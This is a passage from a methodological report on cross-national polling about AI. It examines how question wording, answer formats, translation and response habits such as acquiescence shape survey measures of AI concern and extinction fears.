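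These results matter for the international surveys because the World Risk Poll asks about harm to people in the respondent's country, the World Values Survey asks about humanity, and Pew's item doesn't name anyone. Someone answering Pew may be thinking of her own phone or of society as a whole. If Germans tended to read the item one way and Kenyans the other, that would account for part of the difference between their answers. The gap between concern for one's country and concern for the world may also vary from place to place. Americans in 2018 mostly saw AI's problems as worse elsewhere, but people in a country with weak courts and few AI companies might see them as worse at home.

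Naming a time period seems to matter less. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create or eliminate jobs, and randomly varied whether the question specified 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The averages differed by at most 0.15 points, which was not significant. This gives some support for comparing questions about jobs that name a period with those that don't. In each version, a quarter of respondents said they didn't know.

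### People without an opinion

The share of people who say they don't know depends on the subject and on whether the pollster offers that answer. The 2018 survey always offered "I don't know" on the screen. About 10% chose it when asked if they supported developing AI, and about 25% when asked about jobs. In its American survey of June 2026, Pew Research Center offered "not sure" when asking about AI and jobs. It again left out that option when asking about concern and excitement, and about 2% gave no usable answer there.

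Offering a "don't know" option can create a difference between countries. Zhang and Dafoe compared their American results with Eurobarometer's on whether AI and robots need careful management. In the European Union 88% agreed, compared with 82% in the United States, but 5% of Europeans and 12% of Americans said they didn't know. Among people with an opinion, 93% agreed in both places, so the 6-point difference doesn't show that Europeans were more cautious.

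Whether to exclude people who answer "don't know" depends on why they give that answer. Excluding them makes sense if they have no view, but it makes the public look more decided than it is if they are being cautious because they suspect a trick question.

To measure the effect of a "don't know" option, pollsters would have to offer it to a random half of respondents and withhold it from the rest. None of the AI surveys discussed here did that, so we can only calculate limits on the effect. In the 2018 survey, 84.4% agreed that AI needs careful management and 11.1% didn't know. If those who didn't know had been forced to choose, agreement would have been between 84.4% and 95.5%. On the jobs question, a quarter were undecided, so the range would be 25 points wide.

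### Definitions, order and humanlike descriptions

A definition can change what people think AI is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) describes a test of several definitions. Before reading a definition, some participants described AI as a computation, some as a human creation, and some as a sentient, autonomous entity. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to say that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to focus on the idea that it is conscious.

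Their worries may not have changed. In the Clearer Thinking study, participants rated their concern about 16 dangers, including job losses, deepfakes and superintelligence. A random half read one sentence on each danger, and the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions were vivid, and the one on superintelligence closed with the possible end of all life on Earth. Yet they raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail is unlikely to skew surveys of concern much. But both halves read about all 16 dangers, so the study tested only the effect of adding detail, not the effect of mentioning a danger in the first place.

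An experiment on describing AI in human terms gives some idea of that second effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles to read and questioned them before and after. One version used words such as "think" and "make decisions" for AI models, and the other presented the same facts without them. The articles covered either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems. Another group read openly alarming texts about catastrophic risks. 815 participants passed the reading test.

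Hou and colleagues analysed their results with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't (or the reverse). For 12 of 13 outcomes, including AI's overall impact on society and the fear of losing control over it, the evidence favoured no difference between humanlike and plain language. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. Evidence for no difference is stronger than a failure to find one, though the study could have missed a very small effect.

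After reading the alarming texts, people saw AI's impact on society as less positive (Bayes factor above 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though that was close to the subject of the articles. This group had only 97 people, and their answers were compared before and after reading, so the finding is less reliable than the comparison between the two styles of language.

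The practical lesson for pollsters is that question order probably affects the answers. People asked whether AI is good for society after ten minutes of questions on fraud, job losses and killer drones probably won't give the same answer as people asked this first. A few short questions must have less effect than several pages of warnings, but none of these experiments shows how much less, because none varied the order and reported the result. Hou and colleagues kept much of their question order fixed and name this as a weakness.

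Good survey practice limits the effects of wording and question order without measuring them. Pew randomly switches the order of "more excited" and "more concerned", always puts "equally both" last, and records the order each person saw. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. They introduced AI in the workplace, policing and warfare with a balanced account of benefits and risks, and randomised the order of the three subjects so that no country's answers about the workplace depended on everyone having just read about war.

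### The size of the difference

Almost every wording experiment described here took place in a single country, usually the United States. Langer and colleagues had participants from several countries, but all were native English speakers and more than three quarters were British, so the sample was too uneven for comparing countries. The closest to an international test is the seven-country survey, in which people chose between regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Replacing an emphasis on innovation with one on safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points overall. The effect was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India and not significant in China. This edit changed the policy as well as the wording, but the results show that the same edit to a text can have different effects in different countries.

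To compare the experiments with one another, one can divide each difference by the length of its answer scale.

| Change in wording | Difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" to "robots", careful management (GovAI) | 0.09 of 4 points | 2%, not significant |
| One sentence to a full description of each danger (Travis M.) | 0.14 of 4 | 4%, not significant |
| "AI" to "high-level machine intelligence", support (GovAI) | 0.24 of 4 | 6% |
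| Companies to companies that use AI, trust (Collins and Jones) | 0.42 of 6 | 7% |
| "AI" to "algorithm", fairness of evaluating staff (Langer and colleagues) | 0.74 of 6 | 12% |
| Police to police that use AI, trust (Collins and Jones) | 0.80 of 6 | 13% |
| "AI" to "statistical model", fairness of evaluating staff (Langer and colleagues) | 1.05 of 6 | 18% |

Unlike these shares, some results are reported in percentage points of the public, and they cover a similar range. Swapping "AI" for "robots" changed agreement by about 2 points, and asking about society instead of one's own life changed the share with high concern by 20. The American figures from Pew and Ipsos differ by 12 points, though some of that gap may come from differences between the two samples.

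Two surveys that ask different questions can therefore differ by 10 to 20 points even when opinion is the same. When a survey asks everyone the same question, as Pew did in 25 countries, the wording affects comparisons between countries only if its effect varies from one country to another.

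## Can concern about an AI catastrophe be measured and compared?

Question wording affects survey answers about human extinction even more than answers about everyday worry. The share of Americans who connect AI with the end of humanity ranges from 7% to about 75%, depending on the question.

### Why extinction is hard to ask about

Many people have probably never considered how likely human extinction is until a pollster asks, so their answers vary widely. When Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. A journalist could accurately report either that the most common answer was "almost certainly not" or that about half the public sees at least a one-in-seven chance.

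Careless answers also distort a poll more when few people hold an opinion. Suppose 3% of a country's people expect AI to cause extinction, and one respondent in ten clicks yes or no at random. The poll will show 0.9 × 3 + 5 = 7.7%, most of which comes from random clicking. If 50% held the opinion, the same clicking would leave the result at 50%. In a second country with identical beliefs, where one respondent in five clicks at random, the poll will show 12.4%. The second public will look more fearful, although the only difference is that more of its respondents answered carelessly. Most of the figures below come from opt-in panels, where careless answering is a known problem.

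Pollsters also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. In the 2018 American survey by Zhang and Dafoe, each person rated five "global risks" chosen at random from a list of 15. GovAI's *Appendix B* defines a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. It describes the AI risk as widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment, which would include mass unemployment. Of the 573 people who rated AI, 15% said the harm would be catastrophic, the same share as for a global recession.

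### What each format records

Respondents to the 2018 survey rated the likelihood of harmful consequences of AI within ten years on a scale of probability ranges, and 28% put it at 60% or more. If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the average is about 44%, practically tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15 risks (major natural disasters averaged 70%). But the lowest answer covered everything under 5%, and GovAI coded it as 2.5%, so the answer of someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand was counted as 25 times that. This kind of scale doesn't distinguish well between low probabilities, which is where precision matters most for rare events.

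Letting respondents give any number solves that problem, but a few very high answers can then pull the mean well above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 16.2% among AI researchers, more than three times their median of 5%.

Asking people whether they agree with a statement produces much higher figures. The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey did this with 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least 5% must have agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views, since people could use an AI they control to kill everyone, but acquiescence (the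 habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content) seems a likelier explanation for the overlap. Giving half the sample the opposite statement would have shown how much acquiescence affected the results.

The "global priority" item uses a statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The item measures support for reducing the risk, not how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can still agree because the loss would be so large.

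YouGov, a polling company, also asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In June 2025, 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2025). When YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were. The broader question should have produced clearly more concern, because it covers AI as well as other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. The two surveys took place at different times, which may partly explain why it didn't. Still, answers to the AI question probably reflect general unease as well as a judgment about AI.

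Other formats make people compare AI with other threats, which removes a lot of casual agreement. In a 2023 YouGov poll that covered nine threats one by one, 44% of Americans thought AI might well end humanity and 25% thought an alien invasion might, according to a summary by the radio station 98 Rock, *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023). When YouGov (2025) had Americans choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list in August 2025, the shares fell to 16% for AI and 2% for aliens.

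It also makes each threat's result depend on the others. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 12% chose AI, while among Republicans, 12% chose climate change and 18% chose AI. With samples of this size, the 6-point gap on AI could be chance. Perhaps fewer Democrats chose AI because they had used a choice on climate change, although people who named any cause named only about 2.3 on average, so most could still have added AI.

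In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. A year earlier, 17% of Britons chose AI from YouGov's closed list. AI's lower figure is more notable because the open format raised the figures for other threats (climate change got 58%, against 38% on the list), as nearly everyone filled in all three spaces. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or that they do think of it but worry about looking silly.

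### The 3% of AI researchers

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) also used an open question in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asking 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing most worried them about AI. Their well-known finding is that only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use and 8.8% about misinformation.

This is compatible with the median probability of 5% in the other survey of researchers. A person can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. There were separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to the figure would raise it to as much as 12%, though many of those answers surely had nothing to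 do with extinction.

The 3% cannot be compared directly with a figure for the public, because O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask the public the same open question. Their public comparisons come from British surveys in 2023, including one in which people ticked harms on a list. The 9% of Britons who name AI as a cause of extinction is not comparable either, because they were answering a question about what might cause extinction, and the researchers were asked about their concerns about AI.

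### The American figures side by side

The radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports on a YouGov survey of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely.

| Format | Date | Result for AI |
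|---|---|---|
| Could someday threaten the human race | August 2023 | About 75% |
| Reducing the risk should be a global priority | July 2023 | 70% agree |
| Likely to cause extinction (statement) | May–July 2023 | 48% agree |
| Concern about the end of the human race | June 2025 | 43% |
| Widespread harm within ten years, at least 60% likely | 2018 | 28% |
| Extinction is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% |
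| Up to three causes from a list | August 2025 | 16% |
| Three causes in one's own words | Published by 2024 | 7% |

The top three figures date from the same few months, so changes in opinion are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 25 points between them. The high figures also don't imply strong feelings. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and the share was only about one in 13 among those who said extinction was likely. These voters may think extinction is far off, or they may not have meant "likely" very seriously.

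### Polls taken after alarming news

Pollsters tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments to test the effects of such news, registering their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 10,800 people through the platform Prolific, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

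One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential harm, immediate harm and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people answering this question were mixing up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. From May they therefore also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. These are the effects of reading the existential headlines:

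| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
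| Likelihood, immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

(The adjustment allows for the large number of hypotheses, 69 in all. Values below 0.05 count as significant.)

Only the effect on ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm replicated in a second experiment, and only on the five-point scale. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The one result that supported this, the fall of 0.42 in May, did not recur in June. In the June experiment, people rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, and AI as less capable of causing it. Oddly, they rated the *impact* of the two about equally. Either a ten-point scale leaves no room above "very bad", or people rating an existential risk don't picture everyone dying.

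Polls report percentages, so these averages need converting. If ratings on the five-point scale are roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of about 1.2 (both assumptions), an average rise of 0.25 moves about 8 people in 100 past a cut-off near the middle. The poll would move that much if everyone had just read five alarming headlines, and by less than 3 points if only a third of the public had. News of this kind could therefore produce a small apparent trend between two waves, or a small gap between two countries polled in different weeks, but probably not a gap of 20 points. The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts, and real coverage can go on for months.

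Longer exposure may have a larger effect. At the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, the mean estimate among 89 people who answered before and after rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If newcomers are easier to persuade, poll results will change more in countries where few people have heard the argument.

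A real war had a far larger effect than any of these texts. YouGov found that 43% of Britons put nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction in January 2022. That rose to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the figures for other causes barely moved, and it was still 55% in 2023. A jump after bad news can therefore be a lasting change of opinion, but researchers can only tell by repeating the survey.

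### Which series could show that fear is rising

Few of these items have a second measurement, and fewer have one in a second country.

| Item | Country | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three causes from a list | Britain | 5% (2016), 7% (February 2022), 17% (mid-2023) |
| | United States | 16% (August 2025) |
| Concern about the end of the human race | United States | 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
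| Three causes in one's own words | Britain | 9% (2024) |
| | United States, Netherlands | 7%, 11% |

The British series has the clearest rise. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share naming AI as a cause of human extinction rose from 7% to 17% in 15 months, far more than sampling error could explain. No other cause on the list gained. But YouGov published the result shortly after the extinction statement had made headlines, and the share of Britons expecting an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten. Support for government contingency plans against robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Most of the rise between 2016 and 2022 came without a comparable rise in the share naming AI as a cause.

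YouGov has since repeated the British question. London CND's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* describes a January 2025 wave in which two thirds of respondents chose nuclear war, but it gives no figure for AI. The published figures therefore show the rise in concern about AI only up to 2023.

Whether American concern about an AI catastrophe appears to have risen depends on the starting date. From March to June 2025, it rose from 37% to 43%. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll, so the margin for a difference between two such polls is nearly 6 points, and the rise only just exceeds it. The June figure is still below the 46% that YouGov found in April 2023, in a sample of 20,810. According to MarketingProfs, concern had dropped to 36% by late 2024.

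The April 2023 poll came soon after a widely read open letter called for a pause in AI development, and it had three questions, unlike the later surveys. The AIMS survey used YouGov's exact question within about three months of that poll and found 51.5% concerned, more than 5 points higher, which shows how much such differences can matter. A rise of 6 points between two polls is therefore weak evidence of growing fear. Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 cannot extend the series because its question was worded differently.

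AIMS also tracks concern over time, but about harm in general rather than extinction. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of Americans who agreed that robots or AIs may harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who agreed that they may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. The extinction items appeared only in the 2023 supplement, which the Sentience Institute describes as a one-time survey.

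There is even less evidence for comparing countries. The closed list gives nearly the same result in Britain and the United States, but the waves are two years apart, so a change over time could be hiding a real difference between the countries. The Dutch and American answers in people's own words come from the Existential Risk Observatory, whose samples were much smaller than the British one. If each country's sample had 300 people, a gap between 7% and 11% would not be statistically significant. The figures show that Britons became more likely between 2022 and 2023 to name AI as a cause of extinction. American concern may have risen in the spring of 2025 without passing its 2023 level. There is only one Dutch measurement, which can't show a trend.

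## Do translated questions and answer scales mean the same in every country?

British, American and Dutch respondents answered the extinction questions in two languages. Pew Research Center's 2019 international survey was conducted in more than 45, according to its *Questionnaire Design and Translation*. Translators have to find words in each language for feelings such as "nervous" and "excited". People in different countries also have different habits when choosing a point on an answer scale.

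### What back-translation misses

The traditional check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation. One person translates the questions, a second translates the result back into English without seeing the original, and a third compares the two English texts. The method appeals to survey managers because it lets them check translations in languages they can't read.

Back-translation, which checks a translated question by translating it back into the original language, works badly for words that look similar in both languages but differ in meaning. If a Spanish translator renders "excited" as *excitado*, it comes back as "excited", a perfect match, although to many Spanish speakers *excitado* means sexually aroused. A better translation, such as *me entusiasman*, comes back as "fill me with enthusiasm", which looks like a mistake. Pew's word "concerned" has the same problem in French.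 *Concerné* comes back as "concerned" but means "affected", and a person can be affected by AI without worrying about it.

In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr (2017) examined the method using records from a European survey on quality of life. When more people compared the original with the back-translation, they did not consistently report the same flaws. Behr also compared the results with native speakers' checks of the translations themselves, and found that back-translation had caught some real problems but had raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

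### Translation by a team

Many large academic surveys now use a team method called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) describes the steps. Suppose a team has to translate "AI products make me nervous" into Japanese.

1. Two translators work independently. One chooses *fuan*, unease about what may happen, and the other *kinchō*, the tension people feel before an exam.
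2. A reviewer meets both translators. Because their versions differ, they have to discuss which kind of nervousness the English sentence means.
3. An adjudicator makes the final decision, say for *fuan*.
4. The team tries the question on members of the public, some of whom explain what they were thinking of when they answered.
5. The team records its drafts and reasons, so that the next wave's translators know why it rejected *kinchō*.

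The main advantage over back-translation is that people who know both languages discuss the wording that respondents will read. But some words have no exact equivalent in another language, whatever procedure is used. A Spanish translator of "mostly harm", the negative answer in the World Risk Poll, has to choose between *hacer daño*, which suggests injury, and *perjudicar*, which more naturally includes losing a job.

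The European Social Survey, an academic survey that the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines treat as a model, requires TRAPD. It also requires a translation into every language that is the first language of at least 5% of a country's people, according to the European Social Survey's *Translation*. Pew uses two outside agencies. A local team translates the questionnaire, and a separate firm reviews the translation and checks that decisions are consistent across languages, according to Pew Research Center's *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world* (2022).

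When a survey repeats a question, teams usually start from the old translation. In 2017, the European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey, reviewed and pretested its repeated questions but translated only new questions from scratch (European Values Study, *The TRAPD method for survey translation*). This helps keep results comparable over time. Correcting a poor translation would improve comparisons with other countries but could make opinion appear to change when it had not.

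Outsiders can judge a survey's translation only if they can see the translated questions. The European Social Survey and the World Values Survey have published the questionnaires their national teams used in earlier waves. Pew and the World Risk Poll publish their question lists in English. Ipsos publishes its reports in many languages, but these don't necessarily contain the wording respondents saw.

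### "Nervous" and "excited" in three languages

Ipsos' reports still show how hard it is to translate the two main words in its survey. The table compares the Spanish charts from Ipsos (2026), a German press release from Ipsos (2023), Ipsos' Japanese publication *A.I.に対する世界の見方 2023* (2023), and the Japanese summaries from Ipsos (2024) and Ipsos (2025).

| Published text | "Nervous" | "Excited" |
|---|---|---|
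| Spanish, 2026 | *nervioso* (nervous) | *me entusiasman* (fill me with enthusiasm), but *emocionado* (thrilled or moved) in the summary |
| German, 2023 | *nervös* (nervous) | *begeistert* (enthusiastic, delighted) |
| Japanese, 2023 | *iraira* (irritated) | *wakuwaku* (thrilled with anticipation) |
| Japanese, 2024 | *fuan* (uneasy, anxious) | *wakuwaku* |
| Japanese, 2025 | *fuan* | *kitai* (hopeful, expecting good things) |

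"Excited" is harder to translate into Spanish and German than "nervous". English speakers can easily be both at once, as before a first parachute jump. The German word *begeistert* is closer to approval, so a German with the same feelings might agree only that AI makes her nervous.

The Japanese case could matter more. In 2023, 23% of Japanese respondents agreed with the "nervous" statement, the lowest share among 31 countries and 15 percentage points below Poland, the next lowest. If the version they read used *iraira*, they were answering a question about irritation, and AI products can irritate people without making them anxious.

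It isn't clear whether Japanese respondents saw the word *wakuwaku* in the questionnaire. Ipsos' press release *「AI にワクワクする」を感じている日本人 51％* (2023) presents the report's sentence containing *wakuwaku* as the survey question, which suggests that the report used the questionnaire's wording. But the English original, Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), has a heading about "increased nervousness", which the Japanese version translates as rising *kinchōkan*, a sense of tension. The use of two Japanese words for one English idea suggests that somebody translated the English report without consulting the questionnaire.

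The later results support the same conclusion. Between 2023 and 2024 the published word changed from irritation to unease, but Japan's figure only rose from 23% to 25%. A change in the question itself would probably have moved the figure more. Most likely, the questionnaire stayed the same and only the reports changed, but the results don't show which word respondents saw. Publishing the Japanese questionnaire would show this.

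### Habits of answering

Even with a perfect translation, people in different countries may use the answer scale differently because of response styles, which are habits of answering in a certain way whatever the question. The three best-known are acquiescence (agreeing automatically), choosing the ends of the scale, and choosing the middle.

How much extreme answering and acquiescence matter depends on how the pollster reports the answers. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries are worried. In the first, half of the worried say they are "very worried". In the second, where people avoid strong answers, only a fifth do. The share who are "very worried" is then 30% in the first country and 12% in the second, but the share who are "very or somewhat worried" is 60% in both. Ipsos adds strong and mild agreement together, so extreme answering should have little effect on its percentages,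 but acquiescence still affects them fully.

Pew's question on concern and excitement has no statement to agree with, but its answer "equally concerned and excited" may attract people who prefer middle options. In 2025, 61% of South Koreans chose that answer, while 40% told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous. If both samples represented the same public, at least 21% of South Koreans would give the first answer but not the second. Some of them may be concerned but not nervous, and others may have chosen Pew's middle option because it was in the middle.

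Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports that market researchers tested several versions of an answer scale on 20,000 people in 10 countries. Brazilians and Mexicans chose the ends of the scale most often, followed by Indians, Russians and Chinese. Japanese respondents chose the ends much less often and the middle more often. A ranking by the share who are "very concerned" would therefore tend to put Brazil above Japan even if people in both countries were equally concerned.

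The language of the questionnaire also affects how people answer. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), on Harzing's website, summarizes Harzing's 26-country study, in which people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers to those in their native language. Opinion may therefore look milder than it is in a country where many people answer in English as a second language.

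It is less clear which countries have more acquiescence, so a high level of agreement in a poorer country can't simply be put down to it. Harzing linked both acquiescence and extreme answering to national traits such as collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy, which might suggest more acquiescence in poorer countries. But *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) found that people who favoured extreme answers tended to avoid both the middle and automatic agreement, and that this pattern was more common in less developed countries and among less educated people. *Toward a unification of acquiescent, extreme, and midpoint response styles* (2014) had already found one general habit behind all three styles in eight multi-country surveys.

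Such habits can change a ranking. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* describes a study in which people rated 30 fictional characters as well as themselves. Everyone rated the same characters, so differences between countries in the use of extreme and neutral ratings pointed to differences in scale use. Correcting for them changed the order of the countries. (These short descriptions are a kind of anchoring vignette, a tool for putting answers on a common scale.)

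### Thailand, India and Japan

Ipsos' 2026 results provide an example. The second-to-last column ranks the 32 countries from most to least nervous, and the last column ranks them by the difference between the two feelings, from most to least positive.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous | Rank, nervous | Rank, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 | Joint 5th | Joint 7th |
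| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 | 8th | Joint 7th |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 | 31st | Joint 7th |

A journalist could use the same survey to report either that Thais are twice as nervous as Japanese people or that the two publics feel alike. On its Thailand page, Ipsos (2026) calls the country one of the world's most optimistic about AI. That description fits Thais' excitement but leaves out that their nervousness is 11 points above the 32-country average.

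On the nervousness item, 14% of Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 6% in Thailand and 4% in India, but this difference doesn't explain the contrast. Leaving those respondents out raises the nervous share to 36% in Japan, 65% in Thailand and 66% in India, so a gap of about 30 points remains.

Acquiescence could explain it. Suppose it adds the same number of points, *a*, to both items in a country:

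published excited = true excited + *a*

published nervous = true nervous + *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *a* and leaves the true difference. If *a* is 0 in Japan, 30 in Thailand and 32 in India, the true shares are 47% excited and 31% nervous in all three countries. The whole gap in nervousness between the countries would come from differences in how readily people agree with survey statements.

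But the published figures fit the opposite explanation just as well. If *a* is 0 everywhere, Thais and Indians really are both more excited and more nervous than the Japanese. At least 38% of Thais and 42% of Indians must have agreed with both statements, since the two shares add up to 138% and 142%. That many people could sincerely have mixed feelings. Poushter and colleagues report that when Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, a median of 42% across 25 countries chose it. We can't calculate which explanation is right, because each country has only two published numbers and three unknowns (true excitement, true nervousness and *a*).

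Ipsos' charts include six other agree-or-disagree statements, on topics such as understanding AI, changes in daily life and trusting companies with personal data. Thailand and India are above the 32-country average on all six, and Japan is below it on all six. Japan also has the lowest share of people who say they have a good understanding of AI, at 48%. Acquiescence in Thailand and India, or a reluctance to agree in Japan, would produce this pattern. But none of the six statements is critical of AI, so differences in enthusiasm and familiarity would produce much the same pattern.

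The results from Indonesia and China are a reason to doubt that Asian respondents share a general habit of saying yes, known as acquiescence. Indonesians are about as excited as Thais (76%), but only 43% are nervous. In China, 83% are excited and 40% are nervous, and 58% rejected the statement about nervousness. If acquiescence adds 30 points in Thailand, it must add much less in these countries, or their true nervousness must be extremely low.

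The subtraction also works only if acquiescence adds equally to both items, and it may not. Suppose 40% of Thais agree with any statement and the other 60% answer sincerely. Of the 77% who say they are "excited", 40 points are then automatic agreement and 37 are sincere, so 37 out of 60, or 62%, of sincere respondents are excited. For nervousness, the sincere share is 21 out of 60, or 35%. The difference among sincere respondents is 27 points, compared with the published 16, because automatic agreement raises the lower percentage more. Equal differences in the table therefore don't prove that the three countries have the same balance of feelings.

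### How balanced items help

A person can sensibly agree with both of Ipsos' statements, so agreeing with both doesn't show acquiescence. To detect it, a survey needs statements that contradict each other, such as "AI products make me nervous" and "I feel at ease with AI products". A set of items is balanced if it has equal numbers of statements worded for and against AI.

Here are two invented results for Thailand. To keep the calculation simple, everyone is either nervous or at ease, and acquiescence raises agreement with both items by the same amount.

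| | Agree "nervous" | Agree "at ease" | Sum | Acquiescence | True nervous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real nervousness | 61% | 39% | 100 | 0 | 61% |
| Partly acquiescence | 61% | 69% | 130 | 15 | 46% |

Without acquiescence, the two shares would add up to 100%. In the second row they exceed that by 30 points, or 15 points per item. Subtracting 15 points from 61% gives a true nervous share of 46%. Using only the first statement would give 61% in both rows.

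Some people feel neither nervous nor at ease. If they are 20% of the public, the shares agreeing with each statement should add up to 80%, and a researcher who expected 100% would underestimate acquiescence by 10 points. Using several pairs of statements on different aspects of AI makes such errors less likely. Researchers can then apply a factor model (a statistical model of the attitude behind a set of answers) to each person's answers to all the statements, to separate the habit of agreeing from the attitude.

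Reversing "AI makes me nervous" to "AI does not make me nervous" creates new problems, because careless readers miss the "not" and disagreeing with a negative sentence is confusing in any language. A positive phrase such as "at ease" avoids this but adds another emotion word to translate. Pollsters can instead ask "How nervous, if at all, do AI products make you?" This gives people no statement to agree with, but some people will still favor the extreme or middle answers whatever the question.

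### Answers that people think are safe

People may also give the answer they think others expect. He and van de Vijver found a stronger response style when a third person was present at the interview. Pew interviewed people face to face in some countries and by telephone in others, so such an effect would influence some of its national results more than others. Even people filling in an online questionnaire alone may wonder who can see their answers.

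Political caution can greatly affect how people answer. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compared direct questions about the Chinese Communist Party with list experiments, in which half the sample sees a few harmless statements and the other half sees the same ones plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.2, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Measured support for the party was above 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

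Saying that AI products make you nervous is much less risky than opposing the ruling party, so the effect on Ipsos' question is probably far smaller. Still, the Chinese government promotes AI as a national goal, and some people may prefer to sound enthusiastic about it. The effect should be larger for questions about whether people trust their government to regulate AI than for Ipsos' question.

Subtracting the share of people who are nervous from the share who are excited makes this bias larger. If 5% hide their nervousness and 5% pretend to be excited, the difference grows by 10 points. China has the largest difference of the 32 countries, at +43, and caution may account for part of it. But South Korea has the next largest, at +34, and South Koreans can criticise their government's technology policy freely, so fear isn't necessary to explain a very positive result in East Asia.

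Social pressure can also make people's answers about AI more negative. Ipsos mentions that American graduates booed speakers who promoted AI at their 2026 graduation ceremonies. Such students may be reluctant to admit excitement about AI, in which case a survey would overstate how negative they are.

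## How is it tested whether a set of questions measures the same thing everywhere?

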